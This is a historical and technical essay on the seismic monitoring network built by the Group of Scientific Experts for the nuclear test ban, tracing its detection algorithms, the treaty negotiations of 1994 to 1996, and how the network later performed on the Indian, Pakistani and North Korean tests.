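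Auxiliary stations sent data only on request. The centre located an event from the primary stations' recordings, then requested recordings from auxiliary stations to improve the location. The system could therefore find only events that the primary stations detected. If they missed an explosion, the centre would not request data from a nearby auxiliary station.

The centre contacted auxiliary stations by telephone or over the internet. The internet was cheap and efficient, but the Group doubted that it was secure, fast and reliable enough for a treaty.

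National data centres kept the stations and communication links running, and gave governments access to the results. Many also sent lists of events from their countries' own seismic networks. These networks did not have to meet the test's technical standards, but their lists helped the Group check the main system's results.

In Arlington, computers produced lists of events, which analysts corrected and issued as a daily Reviewed Event Bulletin. According to Ringdal's *Monitoring a CTBT* (NORSAR, 1996), which covers the first year's experience, the system had to handle about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system.

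### Which signals belong together?

An earthquake may produce signals at dozens of stations over many minutes. During that time the same stations also record other earthquakes, quarry blasts and bursts of noise. Before anyone can locate an event, a computer has to identify which signals came from it, a step seismologists call association.

If 40 stations each record ten signals, there are almost ten million ways to choose three signals from three different stations. The programs used in the earlier tests started from a trial location and had handled this many combinations, but Ringdal and colleagues write that the software from 1991 was clearly inadequate for the third test.

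NORSAR already had a better method, generalized beamforming. *A Multichannel Processing Approach to Real Time Network Detection* (Ringdal and Kvaerna, 1989) describes a trial of it on three arrays in Norway and Finland. The method applied the delay-and-add principle of a single array to a whole network, using lists of detected signals instead of the recordings.

The computer starts with a grid of points covering the area of interest and has the travel time of a P wave from each point to each station. When a station detects a signal, the computer subtracts each point's travel time from the arrival time to find when an event at that point would have had to occur. If signals from enough stations give the same time for the same point, the computer declares an event.

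Suppose three stations, A, B and C, detect signals, and P waves travel at 8 kilometres a second. Grid point X is 800 kilometres from A, 1,600 from B and 1,200 from C, so P waves from X take 100, 200 and 150 seconds to reach them. Point Y is 1,600 kilometres from A, 800 from B and 1,200 from C, so the travel times are 200, 100 and 150 seconds.

| Station | Signal arrives | Event time if the source is at X | Event time if the source is at Y |
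|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:01:40 | 12:00:00 | 11:58:20 |
| B | 12:03:20 | 12:00:00 | 12:01:40 |
| C | 12:02:30 | 12:00:00 | 12:00:00 |

All three signals fit an event at X at noon. If the source were at Y, they would have to come from three different events, 100 seconds apart. If a quarry blast near B produces another signal at 12:06:00, that signal counts as a vote for an event at X at 12:02:40, but neither of the other stations recorded a signal that fits that event.

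Real events rarely happen exactly at a grid point, so each vote has to cover a range of times. The global grid had 2,562 points, about 450 kilometres apart. An event could be more than 200 kilometres from the nearest point, and at 8 kilometres a second that would shift an arrival by 25 seconds or more. In the example, each vote could cover 30 seconds on either side without creating a false event at Y. But a wide range lets unrelated signals match by chance. NORSAR's regional version of the method followed the first search with a second one on a denser grid.

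The method avoids trying every combination of signals. With 400 signals and 2,562 points, the computer needs about a million simple subtractions for P waves. Doubling the number of signals doubles this work, whereas the number of possible groups of three would rise eightfold.

The results depend on accurate travel times. Kvaerna and Baadshaug (1992) applied the method to data from the 1991 test, starting with standard tables of global average travel times. The stations stood on very different kinds of rock, so actual times could differ systematically from the tables, especially over distances of less than about 3,000 kilometres. The remedy was to replace the averages with regional values step by step, but this required years of calibration.

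The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid a contractor, SAIC, to develop the Arlington centre's software, which included a worldwide version of NORSAR's method called Global Association. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes how this program works. The program treats one signal, the "driver", as coming from a particular cell of the grid and calculates when the other stations should have recorded the same event. It searches several regions and time intervals at once, then resolves conflicts between the results.

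The Vienna data centre, which inherited this software, accepts an event only if at least three primary stations recorded it. According to *International Data Centre* (2012), each signal must also have arrived at the right time, come from roughly the right direction, and crossed the station at roughly the right speed. The direction and speed checks rule out many unrelated signals whose arrival times match by chance.

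Ringdal and Kvaerna's method made it practical for one centre to process the whole network's data, but it missed some events that the data could reveal. For example, simply counting votes ignores stations that should have recorded an event but did not. A later program, NET-VISA, estimates the probability of both false and missing signals. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than Global Association.

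### How large an event could have gone unseen?

A network's detection threshold is the smallest event that it can reliably detect and locate, usually with at least three stations. A government worried about a particular test site on a particular day may instead want to know how large an explosion could have happened there unnoticed. Threshold monitoring, the second idea that Ringdal and Kvaerna put forward in 1989, provides a continuous estimate of that size.

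For one site and one possible event time, the computer calculates when the waves would have reached each station. It then checks how much the ground moved at those times. Seismologists know from earlier events at the site roughly how strong the signal from an event of a given magnitude should be at each station. If the ground at one station was very quiet when the wave should have arrived, a large event cannot have happened at that site and time.

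In a simplified example, the background noise at three stations is as strong as the signal from an event of magnitude 2.5, 2.7 and 3.0 respectively. If a station needs a signal four times as strong as the noise, its detection threshold is higher by log10(4), or about 0.6 magnitude units. The three stations can then detect events of at least magnitude 3.1, 3.3 and 3.6. All three must detect an event to locate it, so the network's detection threshold is 3.6.

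Threshold monitoring can use the quietest station alone. An event much above magnitude 2.5 would have shaken that station more than the recording shows. Adding a margin of 0.2 for natural variation in signals gives an upper limit of 2.7, which is 0.9 units below the detection threshold. If a quarry blast near the quietest station masks other signals there for a minute, data from the second station still keep the limit at 2.9.

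By the formula for the main Soviet test site, a magnitude limit of 2.7 would rule out well-coupled explosions above about 5 tons. If a state had fully decoupled its test in a large cavity, the same limit would rule out only explosions above about 1.4 kilotons.

Ringdal and colleagues demonstrate the method with recordings from three Nordic arrays on 24 October 1990, the day of the last Soviet nuclear test, at Novaya Zemlya. Each array's own limit rose several times during the day, but most of these peaks disappeared or shrank in the combined result. Apart from the explosion, the main peaks left were two shortly before midnight, caused by earthquakes in Xinjiang, western China, which ordinary detection methods could easily identify. Ringdal and colleagues estimate that the method could improve monitoring of Novaya Zemlya by about one magnitude unit.

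Analysts can use such a limit to identify the minutes when a small explosion could have been hidden and examine them more closely. It does not show whether an explosion took place. The same calculation can give the upper limit on surface-wave magnitude that analysts need when an event's surface waves are too weak to see.

Kvaerna helped to install an experimental version in Arlington. By 1999 the centre was publishing maps of the results online, but Taylor and Kvaerna (1999) report that the centre generated them before checking the reviewed bulletin, so they showed no events. Someone who saw the limit rise on a map could not tell whether a known earthquake had caused it.

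### Stations planned and stations delivered

According to Console, the Group planned in August 1994 to use 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. In 1996 it summarized the first year and a half of operation in a progress report, the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport intérimaire à la Conférence du désarmement*. By then it had nearly all the planned auxiliary stations but only three-quarters of the primary ones.

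| | Primary stations | Auxiliary stations |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in August 1994 | 58 | 93 |
| Sending data in early 1996 | 42 | 85 |
| Had taken part by August 1996 | 43 | 90 |
| In the proposed treaty network | 50 | 120 |
| In the proposed treaty network and already in the test, August 1996 | 32 | 38 |

The last two rows show how much of the treaty's seismic network already existed before the treaty. Negotiators had chosen the network's stations partly to cover the globe evenly, so they left out many of the test's stations. The Group kept some of these to substitute temporarily for treaty stations and to give the Arlington centre a realistic workload. It dropped such stations in regions where the treaty network was almost complete.

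By August 1996, stations in 49 countries had taken part. Eleven more countries had contributed in other ways, bringing the total to 60, compared with 34 in 1991. NORSAR's 1996 paper nevertheless describes recruitment as harder and much slower than expected. Financial and technical help from other governments was essential in bringing in new participants. The Group held regional workshops in Argentina in November 1995 and South Africa in April 1996, and Indonesia offered to host another that October. Dahlman told the Conference that the Group should have started these workshops earlier.

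### How good were the bulletins?

The Arlington centre's reviewed bulletins contained 99,212 events by the time it closed in early 2000. That is more than 50 a day, compared with about 19 a day in the main phase of the 1984 test. The US Geological Survey and the International Seismological Centre used the bulletins to compile their own lists of the world's earthquakes, and Console says those lists improved markedly as a result.

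Evaluators compared the system's bulletins for January 1995 to June 1996 with global and regional earthquake lists to find out what it had missed. The magnitude at which it found 90 per cent of events was about 3.5 in north-west Europe and parts of North America, Central Asia and Australia, and about 4.0 elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. In the southern hemisphere, this threshold was 4.2 or lower in most of South America and as high as 4.6 in remote parts of the southern oceans.

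By the formula for hard rock, magnitude 3.5 corresponds to an explosion of about 50 tons, 4.0 to about 250 tons and 4.6 to about 1,600 tons. These figures assume that nobody tried to muffle the explosion. Even at these magnitudes, the system missed one event in ten, and a larger share of smaller events.

Location accuracy was just as uneven. The Group aimed to locate events to within an area of 1,000 square kilometres on all continents, a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. In northern Europe the system came close to this for 90 per cent of events between magnitude 4 and 4.5. The world average at that level was about 8,000 square kilometres, or a radius of 50 kilometres, so anyone sent to find the site of a suspected test would have had to search eight times the target area.

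The evaluators then used computer models to estimate how well the complete treaty network would perform. They expected it to detect 90 per cent of events at magnitude 4 everywhere except in remote ocean areas, and to meet the location goal once seismologists had calibrated it. According to NORSAR's paper, the models had matched the results in well-covered regions. This is reasonable support for the forecast, but a forecast was most needed in areas that had too few stations to check it.

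National centres checked the results too. NORSAR (1995), for instance, compared the bulletins for January to August 1995 with events that its large array had located on its own. The array had not yet joined the test as a primary station, so the comparison was fairly independent. Ringdal thought that evaluators should know the system well without being responsible for running it. The Group recommended that outside experts continue to review the centre regularly under the treaty.

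In August 1996 the Group itself listed many weaknesses. Calculations of depth and magnitude still needed work. The automatic programs produced too many false events, and the Group expected analysts would always have to review the programs' results. Methods for measuring the features that help identify an event's source still needed testing. The Group had given priority to daily bulletins and devoted few resources to new seismological ideas.

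It also wanted better protection against lost or altered data. Authentication, which lets a recipient check that nobody has changed a station's recordings, was still under development. This mattered less during the test than it would under a treaty, because the participants were volunteers and most of the events were earthquakes, so nobody had much reason to tamper with the data. The test showed that governments willing to co-operate could run the system together, but gave little evidence of how well it would work if a government wanted to deceive the others.

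### Who paid

The Group had no budget of its own, so each country paid for whatever it contributed. The United States paid for the Arlington centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. If that figure held for all five years, the total was about $150 million. The annual cost was about $600,000 per employee, so salaries were probably not the main expense. According to Ringdal and colleagues, developing the software was extremely complex because no similar system existed.

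The United States also paid for many of the communication links between Arlington and stations abroad. Varnum reports in *The United States National Data Center* that, eight months into the test, the US centre was sending data from seven primary stations and eleven auxiliary ones. The Air Force's nuclear monitoring agency ran the centre, which was also forwarding data from stations in Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, the Central African Republic, Ivory Coast, Paraguay, South Africa and Thailand at those countries' request. American money and equipment helped fill the gap in southern data that the 1984 test had revealed.

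This arrangement gave the United States unusual influence over an international system, because it hosted the centre, paid for its software and passed on other countries' data. In 1977 the Soviet Union had refused to rely on a single centre outside its territory, but by the mid-1990s the American role caused little trouble. Ringdal and colleagues recall that the Group settled most questions about the test easily, and credit the trust its members had built up and the widespread desire for a treaty. About ten people from other countries worked at the centre for periods during the test, and participating governments could obtain the data and check the results themselves. The United States also benefited, because its own national centre used the same processing software.

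A greater danger was that the funding might stop. ARPA had cut back its support before when its priorities changed. In April 1976, less than six years after NORSAR was set up to run the Norwegian array, the agency announced that it would reduce the array's size. A similar decision in 1995 or 1996 could have closed the only international data centre during the treaty negotiations. No other participant was funding a comparable centre that could have taken over.

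Relying on one rich country also had an advantage, since the Group could begin before governments had agreed on a treaty or on how to share its costs. But a treaty organisation might not want to pay for the resulting network. Each national centre had arranged its own link with Arlington, and the Group admitted that this arrangement was not the best in cost or efficiency. It recommended a cheaper design for the treaty system.

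### The move to Vienna

In August 1996 the Group recommended that the test continue at least until the end of the year, or until the treaty's preparatory commission could take over and fund the work. The commission's technical staff began building the permanent monitoring system in Vienna in spring 1997. The Arlington centre kept running for almost three more years, so the daily bulletins continued without a gap while the staff prepared the new centre. The Arlington centre had also begun to handle data from the treaty's other monitoring methods, and eventually received data from more than 200 seismic, hydroacoustic, infrasound and radionuclide facilities.

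The United States donated the software and its documentation to the commission. Console records that Vienna received the programs in a series of releases, the last in early 2002. The Group's own documentation of the test, which ran to about 1,000 pages by 1996, provided material for the new system's operating manuals.

Many of the people moved as well, and they already knew the software and its faults. Bernt Hokland, NORSAR's chief seismic analyst, spent eight months in Arlington in 1995 and later worked for seven years as a lead analyst in Vienna. Other analysts and engineers who trained at the prototype centre went to work for the new organisation, and many members of the Group joined its staff or represented their governments on its technical committee.

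Calibration was one of the largest unfinished tasks. NORSAR hosted five annual workshops in Oslo to improve the travel times used to locate events. Ringdal (2001) reports that experts met in April 2001 to review corrections for individual stations in North America, Europe, North Africa, Asia and Australia and recommend a set for the next release of the Vienna software. That software has changed a great deal since then, but *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) describes a processing system in Vienna that still divides seismic stations into primary and auxiliary and uses Global Association to turn their signals into events.

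## What the treaty negotiators took from the Group, 1994 to 1996

On 10 August 1993 the Conference on Disarmament agreed to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, and in December it decided to take the Group's work into account. The talks opened in January 1994, and two months later members of the Group presented their plan for the third global test. According to Ringdal and colleagues, the negotiators realised they could adopt the plan's international data centre directly and save a good deal of money. They also kept the plan's division between primary and auxiliary stations.

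The Group had studied only seismic waves, but the negotiators wanted to detect explosions in the air and the oceans as well as underground. They had to design the other networks during the talks, without the two decades of joint work that had gone into the seismic one.

Peter Marshall, a British government seismologist, co-ordinated the technical work. He had belonged to the Group since 1976 and had taken part in the three-power talks of 1977 to 1980. The Conference's rules required it to make new appointments to every post each year. The working group on verification had a German chairman in 1994, a Swedish one in 1995 and a Russian one in 1996, but Marshall kept his role throughout. In late 1994 the negotiators formed an expert group under him to design the monitoring system. Many of these experts came from the Group.

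The experts first needed to know how small an explosion the system should detect. They prepared options for 100 tons, 1 kiloton and 5 kilotons, and governments chose 1 kiloton. Some delegations feared that the nuclear powers would treat this figure as permission to test below it. Marshall replied that it was only a guide for designing an affordable system, which would in practice detect many smaller explosions.

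### Choosing the seismic stations

The experts based the list of 50 primary stations largely on the stations that took part in the third test. They also asked the Group to propose the auxiliary stations, and by late 1995 Marshall had agreement on 119 of the Group's 128 proposals.

China then asked for an extra station to detect underwater sound north of Norway, and Russia refused. Marshall called a break. Ringdal and his colleague Svein Mykkeltveit, who were in the Norwegian delegation, suggested a seismic station on the island of Jan Mayen instead. When sound travelling through the ocean strikes a steep shore, part of it continues through the rock as a seismic wave, so a seismometer on an island can pick it up. Both countries accepted, and Jan Mayen brought the auxiliary network to 120 stations.

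A harder dispute began in January 1996, when Russia asked for additional stations at or near the nuclear powers' test sites. Several sensitive Nordic arrays surrounded Russia's Arctic site, Novaya Zemlya, and Russia complained that the American site in Nevada was less closely monitored. China objected to closer monitoring of its site at Lop Nor. The nuclear powers settled the dispute by changing the roles and locations of a few stations. A new primary array at Mina, 250 kilometres from the Nevada site, replaced a primary station in California. In Kazakhstan, a station near the Chinese border became a primary array, and one in the west became auxiliary. The number of primary stations remained at 50. The Group's twenty years of joint work had given governments a common way to calculate what a network could detect, but Russia's demand was about equal treatment.

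### Designing three more networks

The treaty's International Monitoring System uses three methods besides seismology. Radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and some also test for radioactive gases. Hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans. Infrasound stations detect sound in the air that is too low-pitched for people to hear. Ringdal and colleagues write that there was little internationally shared knowledge of these methods, so Marshall's experts first had to agree on what each could achieve.

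| Method | Joint international work before 1994 | Experts' proposal | Treaty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Two global tests, with a third in preparation | 128 auxiliary stations, proposed by the Group | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations |
| Radionuclide | Little | 70 to 80 stations, 5 to 10 laboratories | 80 stations, 16 laboratories |
| Hydroacoustic | Little | 16 stations | 11 stations |
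| Infrasound | Little | About 60 stations | 60 stations |

The main independent history of the talks is *Unfinished Business* (2009) by Rebecca Johnson, who reported on them from Geneva for a group of British disarmament organisations. The book describes how experts from two delegations analysed the spread of radioactive material by weather and geography. The experts aimed for a network with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1-kiloton explosion within 14 days.

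Most of the argument over radionuclides concerned the noble gases, especially xenon, which can leak from an underground explosion when solid particles stay trapped. Every delegation in the expert group except China's eventually wanted to monitor them. China argued that the equipment would add greatly to the cost and would help with underground tests only if it was very close to the explosion. It proposed studying the question later. In the final bargaining, China accepted noble-gas equipment at 40 of the 80 stations.

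Russia wanted fewer radionuclide stations and three specially equipped aircraft that could fly to a suspicious site and take samples. Other delegations asked who would own and fly them. Russia dropped the idea as part of the deal that brought seismic stations closer to the American and Chinese test sites.

The experts cut the hydroacoustic network from 16 stations to 11 because of cost. Six of these use underwater microphones, and the other five are seismic stations that detect ocean sound as the one on Jan Mayen does.

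A majority supported infrasound early on, but China and Pakistan preferred satellites and ground sensors that detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Most delegations thought a dedicated satellite system was far too expensive, and satellite images at the time had limited coverage and resolution. Governments could also use their own satellites. China and Pakistan withdrew their objection to infrasound after China gave up on including satellites.

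More delegations were interested in the pulse sensors. China proposed about 60 of them and said that software could distinguish a nuclear explosion from lightning. Other experts doubted it, and the negotiators left the sensors out. They also considered optical sensors on the ground, but these attracted too little interest. The treaty allows its members to change the monitoring methods after it enters into force.

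### How much difference did joint testing make?

Governments agreed on the three newer networks in about two years, so two decades of joint testing were not necessary for agreement on a monitoring network. But testing did affect what they argued about. No government disputed that the system should include seismology, and the late disagreements were about where to put a few stations. Governments were still arguing about whether to use infrasound and noble gas monitoring at all, and they settled those arguments more by bargaining than by new evidence.

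The dispute over whether software can recognise lightning suggests most clearly what a joint test could have contributed. Participants could have run the sensors during a few thunderstorms to find out. No broad international test had taken place, so the sceptics had no strong reason to change their minds.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because the three newer networks also benefited from the Group's work. Dahlman describes the seismic system as a template for them, and they send their data to the same kind of centre. Marshall and many of his experts had worked together for years. Without the Group, agreement on the other networks might have taken much longer.

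The newer methods were also politically easier, because underground explosions had been the difficult case since 1958. Some countries already had experience with these methods but had not shared it. Norway, for example, had hosted an infrasound station in the late 1960s and early 1970s as part of intelligence co-operation with the United States, which became public only in 1997.

Agreement on a network is also weak evidence that it will work well. Dahlman writes that infrasound and noble-gas detection were "in their infancy" during the talks and advanced considerably afterwards. The negotiators therefore took a larger technical risk with these methods than with seismology, where they had already seen a similar network operate.

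### Who decides whether an event was a test?

The treaty, like the Group's 1978 design, leaves each government to judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Some non-aligned countries would have preferred the data centre to state openly that a violation had occurred, but most delegations regarded this as a political judgement for member states.

The negotiators still had to decide how much analysis the centre should do before sending out its results. The United States wanted it to process the data, issue a list of detected events and leave all interpretation to governments. Few governments had the staff and equipment to interpret the data themselves. Many of the others feared that they would vote on suspicious events without being able to assess the evidence.

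Ralph Alewine, an American official, led the discussions on the data centre. In February 1996 he set out three options and presented the one closest to the American position as the cheapest. Other delegations pointed out that it was cheapest only for the treaty organisation. It would be the most expensive option for countries that wanted to take a full part in decisions, because each would have to pay for its own analysis. Germany disagreed with the United States and argued that the centre should use its expertise to filter the data.

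In May the United States accepted a compromise. The centre would use standard criteria to screen out events that appeared natural, apply further filters at a government's request and provide some technical help. The treaty is vague about how the screening should work. Ringdal and colleagues warn that governments still need their own experts to assess the remaining events, which could be particularly difficult for developing countries.

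The Group had built a centre that could give everyone the same list of events, but its tests could not determine how much help a poor country should receive. Most of the Group's members were specialists from countries with seismic institutions, so they were better able to use such a list than many of the diplomats who would have to vote.

### Inspections

Data from monitoring stations may not show whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Once the treaty is in force, its members can ask for an inspection of an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. That size limit matches the Group's target for locating an event.

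An expert group led by the American scientist John Zucca listed the signs that inspectors could look for, such as aftershocks, radioactive gases, craters and underground cavities. Johnson notes that the list resembled the one the Geneva experts drew up in 1958. Most of the disagreement was about who could order an inspection and on what evidence.

The United States wanted inspections to be easy to approve and inspectors to get quick access. China, India, Pakistan and Israel wanted inspections to be a rare last resort, partly because they feared spying. An Executive Council of 51 member states would decide whether to approve each inspection. China wanted approval to require a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, and said it would not sign a treaty that required only a simple majority of 26. In August 1996 China and the United States settled on 30.

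The negotiators also disagreed about whether a government could support its request with evidence from its own satellites and other national sources. The United States called such evidence essential. China and Pakistan said they had been victims of false American intelligence. The final text allows such evidence if it is consistent with "generally recognised principles of international law", which the negotiators understood to exclude espionage.

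### The scope of the ban and its entry into force

For more than half of the negotiations, the five recognised nuclear powers tried to agree on which very small nuclear explosions the treaty would still permit. France wanted a limit of several hundred tons, and some American weapons scientists argued for 500 tons. In 1995 France announced that it would resume testing, and protests followed in many countries. President Clinton then decided that the United States would support a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. Johnson credits the decision mostly to the public reaction. An independent panel of scientists had also examined what such a ban would mean for American weapons, but she thinks technical advice served more to justify the decision than to determine it.

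The treaty therefore prohibits explosions far below the 1-kiloton level used to design its monitoring system. By the formula for the main Soviet test site, a well-coupled explosion of 10 tons has a magnitude of just under 3. That is about half a unit below what the third global test could reliably detect, even in the best-covered regions. Governments accepted this gap. Marshall argued that a state planning a small test could not be sure of escaping detection, but nobody had measured how much this uncertainty would deter a government.

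The terms for entry into force caused the most damage. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Conference had finished in 1992, needed only 65 ratifications to take effect. By 1996 it was approaching that number without the two countries that held the most chemical weapons. To avoid repeating this, China, Russia, the United Kingdom and Pakistan insisted that the test ban should not take effect until every state with nuclear weapons or the potential to build them had ratified it. The negotiators did this indirectly by listing 44 members of the Conference that had nuclear reactors. India was on the list but had already said it would not sign.

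India objected to being named and to the lack of a timetable for nuclear disarmament, and it used the consensus rule to stop the Conference from adopting the text. Australia then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. The Assembly approved it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. India had also refused to let the treaty list its four planned monitoring stations, so the treaty gives their locations as "to be determined".

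### Did the Group make the treaty possible?

Scientists who took part in the Group make fairly modest claims for it. Dahlman, its former chairman, writes that it proved that technical preparation before political talks was possible and "most useful". Ringdal and colleagues say that the Group's tests formed the basis of the monitoring system, but they also say the talks exploited a "window of political opportunity", which they do not claim the Group opened.

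The timing supports this, because the Group had published its basic design in 1978 and run two global tests by 1991, but governments did not begin to negotiate until 1994. Political conditions changed much more abruptly than the Group's work in the years just before the negotiations. The Cold War ended, and the Soviet Union, France and the United States suspended testing between 1990 and 1992. Congress imposed the American moratorium against President Bush's wishes, in a law that also called for negotiations on a complete ban. Britain tested in Nevada, so it had to stop too. President Clinton extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993, and the Conference agreed to negotiate five weeks later.

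Governments also faced a deadline, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had an initial term of 25 years and its members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. Under the treaty, most countries gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation, members could not agree on a final declaration at the 1990 review conference because the nuclear powers refused to commit themselves to test-ban talks. The nuclear powers needed to offer something before the next conference. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, as part of a package that called for a test ban no later than 1996.

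Johnson attributes the start of the talks to these events and to campaigners, including a movement in Kazakhstan that helped close the main Soviet test site. She co-ordinated Greenpeace's test-ban campaign from 1988 to 1992, so she has reason to value campaigning, just as Dahlman has reason to value the Group. But her explanation fits the order of events better than scientific readiness does.

The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) makes a different claim, that the Group helped keep the idea of a ban alive when there was little or no political support for one. This is plausible for the 1980s, when the Group gave officials and scientists from many countries a reason to keep meeting. It is less convincing for 1976, since the three main nuclear powers opened talks the following year. Campaigners, non-aligned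 governments and the UN also kept demanding a ban, so it is hard to tell how much the Group added.

The claim that the Group's work sped up the talks is easier to defend. Without that work, negotiators would have had to design a seismic network and a data centre while negotiating the rest of the treaty, with less than three years to finish. The opportunity might not have lasted. India's position hardened during the talks, and the Conference concluded no other treaty in the following 12 years.

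Even this argument depends on how much verification governments needed. In 1994 Australia, Mexico and Russia thought that existing seismic and radionuclide sources, together with states' own monitoring, could be adequate. The United States wanted a stronger system, partly to persuade its Senate to approve the treaty. The Group's work helped meet that demand, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Doubts about verification were among the main arguments of the treaty's opponents.

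### Did technical study delay a ban?

In 1976 Mexico had warned that technical work could hide a lack of political will. A government that wanted to keep testing could support the research, say that important questions were still open and refuse to negotiate until scientists had answered them. Johnson's list of diplomats' usual delaying tactics includes similar moves, such as burying a proposal in questions or passing it between committees.

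American policy in the 1980s is consistent with this suspicion. From 1981 the United States opposed giving the Conference a mandate to negotiate a ban, while American scientists kept working in the Group and ran one of its data centres. Taking part in the Group evidently did not oblige a government to negotiate.

Dahlman replies that participants did not see the Group as a substitute for negotiations or as a commitment to begin them. The first point describes only what participants intended, and some governments could still have used their work as an excuse not to negotiate. With the second, he concedes part of the objection. But the lack of commitment also helps explain why governments opposed to a ban were willing to send experts. A group open only to governments ready to negotiate would have lost the United States for much of the 1980s.

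To show that the Group delayed a treaty, critics would need evidence that some government would have negotiated sooner without it. The United States had its own reasons to continue testing, and even without the Group it could have argued that a ban was unverifiable. According to Johnson, the non-nuclear states that pressed for the Group did so partly to counter that argument. Once the nuclear powers wanted a treaty, they did not wait for the Group to finish its research. The General Assembly adopted the text in September 1996, when the Group's third global test still had more than three years to run.

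## How the monitoring design has performed since 1996

The first nuclear explosions after the treaty's adoption came in May 1998, while the third global test was still running. The treaty organisation did not certify any station as meeting the treaty's standards until 2000, when NORSAR's large array became the first, according to Ringdal and colleagues. In 1998, governments without their own monitoring systems therefore relied on the network and data centre that the Group had put together for its test.

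### India and Pakistan, 1998

On 11 May 1998 India announced that it had set off three nuclear devices at once under the Thar Desert. Agencies measured magnitudes of about 5.0 to 5.2, and seismologists had little trouble recognising an explosion. But they disputed India's claim that the combined yield was nearly 60 kilotons, because the formula for hard rock gives only 5 to 10 kilotons for those magnitudes. Indian scientists replied that waves from the separate explosions had partly cancelled each other. Stations also clearly recorded Pakistan's explosions of 28 and 30 May.

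On 13 May India announced two more explosions, each of less than a kiloton, but seismologists found no signal from them. These two are exceptions to Ringdal and colleagues' statement that the network detected all the Indian and Pakistani tests.

Threshold monitoring suited this case because analysts knew the site and the day. It could give them an upper limit on the magnitude, but they could not convert that to a yield without knowing what material surrounded the devices. Suppose the limit was magnitude 3. In hard rock, this would rule out anything above about 12 tons and contradict India's announcement. In dry, porous ground, a 1-kiloton explosion may reach only magnitude 3.0 to 3.5, so the maximum yield would be somewhere between 200 tons and 1 kiloton, and the announcement could be true. Seismic data alone could not show which kind of ground surrounded the devices at the desert site.

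### North Korea, 2006 to 2017

North Korea carried out six tests under a mountain at Punggye-ri, and the treaty's network detected all of them. The magnitudes below come from the data centre in Vienna, and the yields are calculated from them using the formula for hard rock.

| Date | Magnitude | Calculated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
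| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 |

Many published estimates are higher, partly because these explosions were deep and deep burial weakens the P wave. Small differences in magnitude also affect the estimate. The US Geological Survey measured the last test at magnitude 6.3 (Phelan, 2026, *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*), which the same formula converts to about 290 kilotons.

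The first test was well below the 1 kiloton that the negotiators had designed the network to detect, and the network was far from complete, but about 20 of its seismic stations recorded the explosion. About 60 recorded the second test and more than 90 the third. Governments received a first automatic location within about two hours, whereas in 1991 the Group had allowed seven days for a final bulletin.

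Radioactive xenon provided evidence less consistently. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station at Yellowknife in Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea, some 7,000 kilometres away and far beyond the range at which China had expected such equipment to help. Stations found no xenon from the larger test of 2009. In 2013 a station in Japan detected it 55 days after the explosion, and for the last three tests the radionuclide evidence was missing or ambiguous. Xenon can show that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot, but governments cannot rely on it to escape from the rock.

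A smaller event followed the 2017 test within minutes, and analysts had to decide whether it was another explosion. In *Calculating Full Moment Tensor Solutions using Earthquake and Announced Nuclear Test Datasets*, Ogden, Selby and colleagues (2025) used the recordings to work out how the rock had moved at the source. For every announced explosion they analysed, at least half of the calculated motion was outward expansion. For the smaller event, 54 per cent was inward, as it would be if a cavity had collapsed. The site has remained seismically active, so analysts would have to distinguish any small new test from local earthquakes. Phelan reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 of these since testing began.

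Ringdal and colleagues conclude that the Indian, Pakistani and North Korean tests confirmed that the treaty's verification provisions are adequate. The tests are good evidence that the network and data centre work, but weaker evidence that they would detect cheating, because all three governments announced their tests and none had signed the treaty.

### What the network can detect now

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026) reported in February 2026 that 307 of the planned 337 facilities were certified and operating, only four more than in November 2021. Certification does not guarantee that data arrive. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), mentions a 2020 American complaint that China was blocking the organisation's access to seismic sensors on Chinese territory.

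According to the CTBTO, the system can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, half the yield that the negotiators used as their guide. In hard rock, 500 tonnes corresponds to about magnitude 4.2, which is slightly less sensitive than the magnitude 4 that the Group's evaluators forecast for almost the whole world in 1996. However, the evaluators forecast what the network would detect, while the CTBTO's figure is for events it can identify as consistent with a nuclear test. The 500-tonne figure is also not broken down by region. During the third global test, the threshold in remote southern oceans was as high as about 1,600 tons. If the 500-tonne threshold now applies there too, the system has improved most in the areas where coverage was worst.

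*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020, using waveform* (Kitov, 2026) provides an independent check for one region. It counts the events in the Vienna centre's bulletins from 2003 to 2025 for an area that includes China's Lop Nur test site. Earthquakes become more common at a regular rate as magnitude decreases, so a shortage of small events shows the magnitude below which a list is incomplete. For this list of more than 5,000 events, that magnitude was about 4.0. The third global test had found about the same level for most of the northern hemisphere, so the forecast has proved accurate for this region.

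Stations often record smaller events that the centre's standard methods miss. Kitov uses cross-correlation, which compares a recording with the waveform of an earlier event from nearly the same place. A matching shape can reveal a signal too weak to stand out from the noise. In earlier trials, analysts reviewing the method's results found 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the centre's criteria.

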